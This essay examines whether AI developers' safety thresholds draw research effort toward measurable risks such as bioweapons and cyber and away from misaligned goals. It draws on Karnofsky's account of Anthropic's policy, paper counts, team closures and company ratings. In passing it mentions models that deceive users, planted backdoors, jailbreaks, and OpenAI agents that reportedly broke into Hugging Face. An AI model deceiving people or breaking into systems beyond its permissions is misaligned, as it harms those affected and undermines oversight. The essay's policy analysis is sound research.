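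One of their examples is Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol. A 1982 study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and that gene attracted researchers' attention for years. Researchers did not establish until 1999 that mutations in another gene, ABCA1, cause the disease.

Moderately promising genes might be more common in diseases that are hard to make progress on. To address this, the economists relied on researchers' tendency to start with genes that humans share with mice, because experiments on mice are cheaper. If a disease has many moderately promising genes among the shared ones, researchers are more likely to find one early because those genes are convenient to study. The effect persisted when the economists used only this variation. The study is still a working paper without peer review, and the score that classifies the genes depends partly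 on how many sources support a gene's link to a disease, so it may partly reflect how much attention the gene has had.

Some of this probably carries over to AI safety. Safety methods are often public, so a company can copy what works elsewhere and leave the riskier research to others, much as the players left the exploring to each other. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced bioweapon classifiers similar to its own. (Copying a good safeguard is also exactly what one would want them to do.)

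But the players knew what the ruby was worth, while a test score shows how dangerous a model might be, not how much a research project would achieve. The players also had exactly one choice per turn, so the experiment can't show whether a threshold makes a company hire more people, which determined the result in the worked example. At most, the experiment makes herding among safety researchers more plausible.

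### Jailbreaks and classifiers

The best direct evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own view of what Anthropic's old policy had done well and badly. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of frameworks like Anthropic's. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy, began pushing for a major revision a month later, and led the work on version 3.

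Karnofsky had hoped that frameworks would act as forcing functions, commitments that make an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone. A company that says a model with certain abilities isn't safe without certain protections will be embarrassed if it fails to put them in place. He didn't think the commitments had to be unbreakable for this to work.

Karnofsky's main success story is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, one of Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, largely because level 3 required strong resistance to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to these jailbreaks without something very like its policy.

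Research was only part of the work. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products without making the products too slow or expensive. Other staff dealt with complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided which customers should get exemptions, and made sure companies offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer kept track of decisions that might affect it.

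Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the threshold drew research effort. Timing alone couldn't rule out that concern about bioweapons led to both the policy and the safeguards, but his claim is about what would have happened without the policy. He says companies don't usually prioritize this kind of goal, and his strong impression is that Anthropic did because of the policy.

But he is "pretty uncertain" that the goal merited all the energy it got. He leans towards thinking the classifiers were a better use of the researchers' time than what they would have done instead, because the project was fairly quick and produced something useful, but he concedes that this isn't obvious. He doesn't put weapons made by novices among the very worst dangers from AI, and he wonders whether it might be better to make models moderately resistant to jailbreaks on many topics than highly resistant on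 a few.

However, he thinks Anthropic learned things that would help it defend against other kinds of misuse. In the multitask model, that would make s smaller, or even negative. He doesn't estimate how large this benefit was, and skill at stopping misuse may not help much with a model whose own goals are the problem.

Karnofsky also doubts that the threat of a pause made people act. He thinks the old policy influenced people mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that leadership had publicly committed to a goal, so anyone who put that goal at risk would meet resistance. If he is right, a public goal might attract effort even without a measurable threshold.

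### Model weights and ordinary security

The policy also required what Anthropic called level 3 security. This requirement led the company to focus on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards.

One of the main measures limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. For example, if a model's weights took up a terabyte and an intruder could send out only one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than eleven days, giving the company time to notice.

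Karnofsky credits the policy with getting Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster, which he thinks was good. He is less sure about the focus on protecting model weights. He considers the limits on outgoing data a fairly good bet, but worries that these projects led the company to invest too little in the "unsexy" side of security, meaning the many small improvements that would protect against a wide range of threats.

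In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky already thought that companies should protect against sabotage and backdoors as well as theft. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, such as secret loyalty to a particular person. Work on backdoors overlaps with work on misaligned goals, since both are about aims the developer didn't intend.

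This is the closest Karnofsky's account comes to describing displacement, but he says only that he worries it "may" have happened. Anthropic's security team also grew from two part-time people to a few dozen and was due to double again, according to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by an outside observer. Ordinary security may therefore have had more people than before, but fewer than it would have had under a different policy.

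The case also doesn't fit the streetlight critique very well. Small security improvements aren't especially hard to measure. Protection of the weights wasn't especially easy to measure, since Karnofsky says that staff disagreed about what level 3 security meant. Some thought that skilled employees with permission to use the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had in mind a lower standard, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data. If the policy drew effort away from ordinary security, it did so by naming one goal and leaving out others, which were not necessarily harder to measure.

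### Standards nobody could meet

The jailbreak requirement was demanding, but Anthropic could meet it. The higher levels were harder, because people generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights against theft by states at levels 4 and 5. Anthropic's leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such security ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so much that it would amount to a pause.

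As a result, work on level 3 stopped being urgent. The teams could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or make gradual improvements and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

The simple multitask model doesn't predict this, because its worker earns a little more for every bit of extra output. The reward for meeting a threshold is closer to all or nothing. A team has a strong reason to do a year's work that would raise its chance of meeting a standard from 40% to 80%, but very little reason if the work would only raise it from 0% to 1%, however large the penalty for failing. A threshold should therefore draw the most effort when the required safeguards are only just within reach, and raising the penalty for missing an impossible threshold won't draw much more.

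Karnofsky concludes that a good forcing function needs a goal that is ambitious but achievable and will still look worthwhile later. Anthropic had instead worked out its higher standards by asking what would make the risk low. Karnofsky's conclusion suggests that simply writing a threshold for misaligned goals may not fix their neglect. A threshold that required proof that a highly capable model was safe might not attract much research if no known research could provide that proof.

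### Pressure on the verdict

Thresholds also affected how Anthropic judged its models. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky thought this would greatly damage the company and bring the public little visible benefit, because Anthropic couldn't have shown convincingly that the danger was real. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He says he felt this pressure himself, but doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Elsewhere in the post, he says the old policy was distorting work on risk assessment and safeguards every day.

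Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework allows for this too, since a worker may be able to improve the measurement without improving the work. They mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to a state test. Anthropic's position was harder in one way, because the company both took the test and marked it, and could also have changed the standard. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher levels to be easy to comply with, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

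This kind of distortion can occur even if no researcher changes subject. It also affects the risks that are supposedly well measured, because a developer under pressure may run fewer difficult tests or interpret unclear results generously. So a threshold can make the measurement it depends on less trustworthy, and the effect should grow with the burden that crossing the threshold places on the developer.

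Later events are at least consistent with Karnofsky's account. After dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that its threshold for automated research had been met. But AI had also advanced by then, and the new threshold was defined differently, so the absence of a penalty may not be why Anthropic made the declaration.

People can accept Karnofsky's description of the pressure without accepting his remedy. He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would be a bad idea in current conditions because competitors would treat it as an opportunity, so he sees the old requirement as a design flaw. Someone who thinks Anthropic should pause in those circumstances would say the requirement was working as intended and the company didn't want to comply. They might prefer to keep the penalty and let an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

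### How much weight to give Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky has reasons to favour some of these conclusions. He led the revision, so he benefits if readers believe the old policy was distorting Anthropic's work. His wife is one of Anthropic's founders, which gives him a large financial stake in the company, and the new policy spares it a possible pause. He was also an early promoter of frameworks, so he has an interest in finding that they achieved something, which might make him too generous about the classifiers.

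His doubts about the classifiers and the focus on weights are more credible because they make no one look good. He once argued for the focus on weights himself and takes some of the blame for it. He was also well placed to observe the relevant decisions. But he gives no staffing numbers or budgets, and his account covers only one company.

At least one outside critic agrees with part of his diagnosis. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it. He still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promises. Habryka's comment supports the claim that the higher standards were unrealistic, but it isn't independent evidence of how they affected anyone's work.

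Karnofsky warns in general terms that safety-minded employees often do much of the work that these policies create, and that very demanding policies could divert them from what should be their top priorities. He doesn't name those priorities or give an example of an employee who was diverted. This warning is the closest he comes to reporting that alignment research lost people, money or computing time because of the thresholds. He also doesn't say what the classifier researchers would have done instead, which might have been alignment research or other work on misuse.

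His silence isn't strong evidence that alignment research was unaffected. He was explaining a policy change, not auditing Anthropic's research, and even insiders can easily overlook projects that never started. Still, he was looking for harm done by the old policy, so he had good reason to mention a loss of alignment research if he knew of one.

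## What outsiders can observe: published research, teams and ratings

If thresholds took people or computing time away from research on misaligned goals, outsiders might see companies publish fewer papers on the subject, close the teams that study it, or get poor marks from independent raters. Some of this has happened, but thresholds are only one possible cause.

### What companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes technical research on making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. It identifies 80 such papers and puts each in the category that fits it best.

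| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reasons from its internals) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 | 3% |
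| Small demonstrations of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 | 0% |

How much of this research was about misaligned goals depends on what counts. Only 7 papers, or 9%, are clearly relevant, covering power-seeking, honesty and demonstrations of misalignment. Adding interpretability and human feedback brings the total to 57, or 71%. That is probably too high, because training on human feedback also makes chatbots more useful, so companies would do much of it even if nobody worried about safety. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that already work over speculative ones such as debate, in which two models argue and a person judges between them.

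Safety evaluations, the category closest to thresholds, made up only 11% of the papers. Research on dangerous capabilities may have had an even smaller share, because the category also covers tests of how a model is inclined to behave.

These figures are most useful as a baseline, because Anthropic and OpenAI adopted frameworks only in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Published research on power-seeking seems to have been scarce before thresholds could have had much effect, so thresholds probably didn't cause the scarcity, though they may have prolonged it.

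Delaney and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies do the safety research that improves their reputation, satisfies regulators or makes their products more useful. This would give them little incentive to research power-seeking. A model that manages a supply chain has to plan ahead and pursue its objectives persistently, and training it to seek power less might make it worse at the job. Companies would have this reason to neglect the subject even without thresholds for bioweapons.

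*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a later and broader count. It covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at six American universities or five companies (the same three, plus Meta and Microsoft). Strauss and colleagues used a language model to sort the papers into eight categories and found that the companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while paying less attention to bias.

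Testing and alignment research both seem to be doing well, so tests don't appear to have driven out alignment research. But Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback, so a paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions could count. Their figures therefore can't rule out that work on hidden or dangerous goals shrank while alignment work with more commercial value grew.

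Strauss and colleagues are most worried about the lack of research on what happens after a model's release. Only 4% of the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. In more than five years, the five companies produced about six papers on flattery, persuasion, addictive features or reward hacking. The researchers found these by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some. Gradual disempowerment would fall into this gap, because it depends on how people and institutions use models.

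Strauss and colleagues come close to the streetlight critique when they say that benchmarks built from known failures confine researchers to what they "already know how to measure". But they blame the gap on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that emphasises unlikely catastrophes and treats the model itself as the source of danger, not on thresholds. They count research on misaligned goals among the areas that have benefited.

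*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. It counts keywords in 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications from 2015 to 2025, and finds that "alignment" has recently become a technical focus of the publications. However, a company can use the word more often without doing more alignment work.

### What companies don't publish

Both counts of papers leave out much of the work that thresholds are supposed to attract. Delaney and colleagues have no separate category for biology or cyber. They also exclude research on preventing the theft of models, so they would have missed most of the security work that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's policy. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of a new model.

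Companies also have good reasons to keep some research private. A paper on how a model resists attack might help attackers, and a detailed account of what a model knows about viruses could be more dangerous. Delaney and colleagues note that published research might also benefit competitors and foreign governments. They think robustness research is especially likely to stay unpublished, whereas companies can publish interpretability research with relatively little risk.

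So published papers probably make the share of effort going to misaligned goals look larger than it is. They could also hide a change in that share. Suppose a company publishes 90% of its projects on misaligned goals but only 20% of those on biology and cyber. The table shows what outsiders would see if the company moved 20 projects from misaligned goals to biology and cyber.

| | Projects on misaligned goals | Projects on biology and cyber | True share on misaligned goals | Share in published papers |
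|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50% | 82% |
| After | 30 | 70 | 30% | 66% |
| After, if the company also becomes more secretive | 30 | 70 | 30% | 79% |

In the last row, the company publishes only 10% of its biology and cyber projects. Its work on misaligned goals has fallen by 40%, but the published share has barely changed.

Publication habits changed around the time companies were adopting frameworks. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons. Simply comparing papers from before and after a framework would therefore confuse changes in what researchers worked on with changes in what their employers let them publish.

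### Growth across the whole field

Thresholds might also influence researchers who don't work for the companies that write them. Silva (2026) argues in *Whose Safety?* that frameworks determine which evaluations get built, and that these evaluations influence which research can get funded and published. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

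Safety papers made up 0.5% of the accepted papers in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025. Because the conferences also grew, the number of safety papers rose from about 35 a year to about 1,300. If a topic's share of safety research had halved over those years, the number of papers on it would still have risen more than fifteenfold, so it is hard to argue from shares alone that a topic has lost researchers. We also can't tell from these figures which topics grew the most, because Silva's definition of safety puts misalignment and weapons in the same class.

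The paper's best evidence for the streetlight critique is that 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, but frameworks may not be the cause. Machine-learning researchers have long used automated benchmarks, so the useful comparison would be with non-safety papers at the same conferences. If those rely on automated metrics just as heavily, safety researchers may simply have adopted the habits of their field.

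Silva's main concern is racism against Black people, which the selection claim has difficulty explaining. Discrimination is often fairly easy to measure. Researchers have compared the error rates of facial analysis across groups and have shown that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. Yet most frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's among the exceptions, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Evidently, developers include a measurable risk only if they also consider it catastrophic, and Silva thinks that judgement reflects whose lives they have in mind.

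Some evidence suggests that interest in risks that have thresholds is growing. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that AI safety overlooks addiction and the loss of human skills, finds that attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has grown in companies' AI initiatives over the last two years. The pull claim predicts this growth, but models also became much better at hacking in those years, which would have attracted attention even without thresholds.

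### Teams that closed

Companies also reveal something about their priorities when they reorganise their staff. OpenAI has closed its Superalignment team, its AGI Readiness team and, early in 2026, its Mission Alignment team. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything people can.) According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, OpenAI has gradually dismantled the part of the company most concerned with long-term risks.

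In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays that the team closed at the end of July and that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and cyber.

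OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. As Constantin points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now have these responsibilities, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a Preparedness team still exists.

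The three areas OpenAI named are its three tracked categories, and the teams it is known to have closed worked on broader problems. A streetlight critic might naturally conclude that OpenAI has kept the work its thresholds require and given up the rest.

The details fit this story less well. The Preparedness team did much of the work on measurable risks, so breaking it up didn't obviously favour that work. Its head, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves, according to Adnkronos. Self-improvement is a tracked category, but it is the one OpenAI has the most trouble measuring.

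OpenAI may instead have wanted to bring safety and research closer together. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety teams would replace the head of safety. That could make safety research more influential or leave it less protected from commercial pressure.

Another possibility is that OpenAI was simplifying its organization before selling shares to the public. It reportedly described the change as streamlining, and safety staff weren't the only ones affected. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) notes that the chief revenue officer was about to leave and that a former chief operating officer had recently left.

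The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team looks more like displacement, because it came after OpenAI adopted its first framework. But when Jan Leike, one of the team's founders, resigned in 2024, he complained publicly that OpenAI was putting products ahead of its safety culture. He was in a good position to know what his team was competing with, and his complaint did not blame bioweapons tests.

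Outsiders also can't tell from a team's closure what happened to its research. Its members might continue the same projects under another manager or at a competitor. If they move to a competitor, the company loses the work but the field doesn't. None of the reports gives figures for staff or computing time by subject.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute tries to judge the quality of companies' safety work in its index. The Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. A panel of seven experts then graded each company in each domain against absolute standards, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

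| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous capabilities, the quality of elicitation, and uplift trials with people. Existential safety covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its monitoring and control of its own models, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI scored a full grade lower in existential safety than in risk assessment, and no company scored higher in existential safety. Critics would expect this pattern if thresholds improved companies'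 testing but not their work on harder problems.

But a low grade isn't evidence of low effort, because the panel used absolute standards and nobody yet knows how to guarantee control of a system much more capable than people. A company could double its spending on the problem and still get a D. The grades also describe a company at one point in time, so they can't directly show displacement.

The pattern across companies is more informative, and it is some evidence against displacement. The three companies with the best frameworks also got the three best grades for existential safety, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had no published framework, all got an F. If thresholds took a lot of effort away from existential safety, one might expect companies without a framework to do relatively well in it.

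This is weak evidence, because a company that cares about safety is likely both to write a better framework and to do more research. The three leaders may also have more people and money for safety work. The same panel gave all the grades, so a good impression of a company in one domain may have carried over to the others. Still, the evidence suggests that any displacement is small compared with the differences between companies that take safety seriously and those that don't.

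Some of the panel's comments support the critics in another way. Reviewers questioned the reliance on interpretability and on monitoring models' written reasoning because "detection is not prevention". A company can study misaligned goals extensively and still concentrate on the part that produces measurements. If it gets better at catching a model that deceives its users, but not at training one that doesn't, there is a streetlight effect within alignment research that counts of alignment papers wouldn't reveal.

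### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The index grades what companies do, while SaferAI's study covers only their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

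| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on finding unknown risks, which helps explain the low median for risk identification. Stelling and colleagues also describe precautions against loss of control as vastly underdeveloped, because companies usually list open research questions instead of safeguards. Both results fit the critics' view that companies prepare for familiar, well-defined risks.

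The scores for risk analysis and evaluation fit the streetlight critique less well. This dimension includes setting the highest acceptable level of risk and choosing measurable indicators for it. A framework combining the best parts of all twelve would score only 28% here, by far the lowest such score for any dimension. If measurability had shaped the frameworks very strongly, measurement ought to be one of their strengths. Companies appear to have chosen some risks partly because tests for them existed, without then specifying precisely what the tests should show.

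The study can't show how much work any company does. Stelling and colleagues caution that written commitments may not reflect actual practice, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company might do excellent research on misaligned goals without mentioning it in its framework, or promise to search for unknown risks and assign nobody to do it.

### The demand for measurable thresholds

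The raters who criticize companies for viewing risk too narrowly also want more measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues complain that words such as "severe" and "acceptable" leave too much open to interpretation.

This demand could keep companies focused on what is easy to measure if they try to improve their scores, as Stelling and colleagues hope they will. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, and a month of work would add 40 points on the criterion for measurable thresholds but only 5 on the one for finding unknown risks. A company that wanted a higher score would spend the month on thresholds, as the multitask model predicts. It could set a numerical threshold for a risk it already tests for, or choose a crude proxy for one it doesn't.

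But the raters have a good reason for wanting precision. If a threshold is vague, a company can decide what it means after seeing the test results, when a lot of money may depend on the answer. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic suggests this is a real problem. A precise threshold can still be bad, but outsiders can at least tell whether the company kept to it.

A rater can ask for both precision and breadth without contradiction. The Future of Life Institute also advises Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection, and xAI to test for more kinds of dangerous capability. Stelling and colleagues have separate criteria for finding unknown risks, including open-ended testing for problems nobody has defined. They also accept qualitative conditions, as long as others can check whether a company has met them. A condition such as "Outside reviewers have examined the company's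 evidence on sabotage and published their disagreements" contains no number, but anyone could check it.

The tension comes more from how raters combine the results than from what they ask for. A single overall score lets a company make up for ignoring unknown risks by doing better at something easier, which is harder to do with separate scores. OpenAI's overall grade in the index is a C, but the table also clearly shows its D+ for existential safety. A rater could go further and cap the overall grade at one step above the lowest domain grade, although this would penalise companies heavily for problems that nobody knows how to solve.

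Raters can have a streetlight problem of their own. They rely on public documents and survey answers, so they can't give a company credit for work it keeps secret. A company that does good research but documents it poorly may also get a lower rating than it deserves.

### A comparison that could settle displacement

The best test would measure how companies' division of safety work changed after they adopted thresholds, and compare that with the change at similar companies without thresholds. Suppose the share of safety researchers working on misaligned goals fell from 30% to 20% at companies that adopted thresholds, and from 30% to 26% at the others. The share would presumably have fallen by four percentage points anyway, so thresholds would be responsible for the other six.

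Even then, one would need to know how large the safety teams would have been without thresholds. If a company's team grew from 100 people to 200, 40 of them would now work on misaligned goals. Without thresholds, 26% of the team would do so. If the team would have reached 200 anyway, that is 52 people, and thresholds would have reduced the number working on the subject by 12. If the team would have reached only 150, it is 39 people, and thresholds would not have reduced the number.

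There are few similar companies to compare. The leading American developers all have frameworks, and companies without one, such as DeepSeek, differ from them in too many other ways. Researchers could use the differences in when companies adopted frameworks, from Anthropic in 2023 to xAI in 2025. But with so few companies, one company's preferences can distort the result. For example, most of the interpretability papers that Delaney and colleagues found came from Anthropic, and they suggest this might reflect the company's particular values and history.

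Comparing topics within one company would avoid some of these problems. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion and kept the one for cyber. If thresholds attract effort, work on persuasion should have declined afterwards relative to work on cyber, and a general hiring boom couldn't explain the difference because it would have affected both topics. But OpenAI might have dropped persuasion because its researchers were already losing interest, and the new hacking abilities of its models would also have drawn people to cyber.

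Counting papers wouldn't work for this comparison, because five companies together published only about six on persuasion and related subjects in more than five years. The comparison would require records of staff and computing time by topic, which only the companies have. The Future of Life Institute already includes nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams in its survey, and the Institute could also ask for those figures for each year since 2022.

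## The case for starting with measurable risks

Even if thresholds pull effort towards measurable risks and draw some researchers away from work on misaligned goals, a developer could argue that measurable risks are the right place to start. Some of the arguments for this view have much more evidence behind them than others.

### A promise that others can check

If a company promises to take misaligned goals seriously, nobody can say for certain that it has broken its promise. A promise with a testable condition is harder to evade. Karnofsky argued for such if-then promises in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he joined Anthropic full-time.

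His main example is a model that could coach someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggests imagining an attacker with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give the attacker a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. Nobody could run that exact experiment, but people who disagreed about a model would at least be arguing about the same question.

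This kind of promise can also win support from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects such a model next year will think the promise brings protections soon, while someone who never expects one will think it requires little more than some testing. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out such promises voluntarily, auditors and standards bodies would then refine them, and governments would eventually make the workable ones law. He didn't think voluntary promises could keep risks low by themselves.

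Regulators could in principle limit risk directly, as they do in other industries. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. They think estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable for such a rule. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which model abilities would raise risk above that limit, and then base most decisions on tests of those abilities. Companies should choose the limit in advance, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable.

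In the same paper, Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that skip the first step may choose abilities that don't matter much, or set thresholds at different levels of risk without realising it. Suppose a company sets its cyber threshold at a level of ability that would cause 10 expected deaths a year without safeguards, and its autonomy threshold at a level that would cause 1,000. A model just below both thresholds gets no extra safeguards, so the company tolerates a hundred times as much risk from autonomy as from cyber. This warning is close to the streetlight critique, although Koessler and colleagues recommend capability thresholds. They add that a company could fix the imbalance without any thresholds, just by estimating the risks and dividing its resources accordingly.

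Requiring a test also need not exclude risks that have no good test yet. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, asks only that the description of a dangerous ability be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to talk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Testers can then design cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. If a model passes the limit eval itself, its developer has no practical way left to show that it is safe and should assume that it may well be dangerous.

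By that standard, one could also write a checkable rule about misaligned goals. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines one from 2020, under which companies would pause if a model showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, and that companies should act as if they had made the promise. The condition is observable, though many people would reject the rule as too strict because "looks like" would cover much minor misbehaviour, and the post admits that nobody knows which protections would justify ending the pause. Enforceability is therefore a better reason to leave out gradual disempowerment than to leave out misaligned goals.

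Existing thresholds are also harder to check than the argument suggests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several outside experts said the models involved seemed to have reached the Critical level for cyber. One of them, the founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also saw room for dispute (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities "of all severity levels", and it wasn't clear whether the ones in this attack were severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold. Still, the critics could ask whether OpenAI was complying with a specific sentence, which they couldn't have done with a general promise to be careful.

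### Where to look first

The man under the streetlight may be more sensible than the joke implies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his keys are in the light and an 80% chance that they are in the dark. If he searches the right area, he would find them 90% of the time in the light but only 10% of the time in the dark.

| | Chance the keys are there | Chance a search finds them if they are | Chance the next search succeeds |
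|---|---|---|---|
| Light, at first | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Dark, at first | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Light, after one failed search there | 2.4% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Dark, after one failed search in the light | 97.6% | 10% | 9.8% |

The man looking for his lost keys should start under the streetlight, even though they are probably somewhere else. If he finds nothing there and nothing else changes, he should make his next 15 searches in the dark before looking under the light again.

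He could also fetch a lamp. Suppose that takes as long as one search and would raise his chance of finding the keys in the dark, if they are there, from 10% to 50%. If he has time for only two searches, looking once in each place gives him a 26% chance of success, while fetching the lamp and then searching the dark gives him 40%. He should fetch the lamp as long as the chance that it works is better than about 36%. If he has time for three searches, that threshold falls to about 21%, because he can search twice with a working lamp.

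This is a good argument for having started with biology and cyber. In 2023 developers knew how to write tests in those fields and how to build at least some safeguards, while research on misaligned goals had few established methods. But the argument doesn't justify focusing on those fields indefinitely, and it suggests that better methods for studying misaligned goals would be very valuable. A company with decades to prepare should spend more on developing those methods than one that expects dangerous models next year.

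Defenders can reply that AI companies need to keep testing for measurable risks such as bioweapons, because a new model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Biological weapons and misaligned goals could also both turn out to be serious problems, unlike the single set of keys in the streetlight story, so finding one wouldn't be a reason to stop looking for the other.

These percentages are invented, and people disagree about the real probabilities. Karnofsky lists only abilities that might emerge relatively soon, which is a reason to deal with them first. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, considers misuse in biology and cyber relatively low-stakes, at least when a company runs the model on its own servers. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he predicts that small-scale misuse will probably come first, and that the company can then withdraw the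 model. If he is right, the most serious risks are less likely to be among the measurable ones than defenders think.

A company that starts with measurable risks also needs a way to move on to less measurable ones. OpenAI plans to develop threat models and tests for its research categories, but the plan has no deadline. OpenAI must finish testing the tracked categories before each covered release, so if staff are short, the work on research categories can be postponed.

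### Models too weak to be dangerous

A model that can't do serious harm is safe even if its goals are terrible, so developers may not need to know what a weak model's goals are. They can test its abilities, which is easier, and begin protecting against bad goals once the model is capable enough for those goals to be dangerous. Misaligned goals then don't need their own threshold, because crossing a capability threshold already triggers the protections.

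None of the six entries on Karnofsky's list of dangerous abilities is about a model's goals, but an entry might require "assurance against rogue AI" as a protection. He means a strong plan, ideally one that most alignment researchers would accept, for preventing, detecting or countering a model that seeks power against its developer's wishes. Anthropic relies on the same reasoning in its threshold for misaligned systems. It expects that the case for safety may at first be simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations". As models improve, the case will have to include things like monitoring, restrictions on what models can change inside the company, and evidence that they aren't inclined to deceive people.

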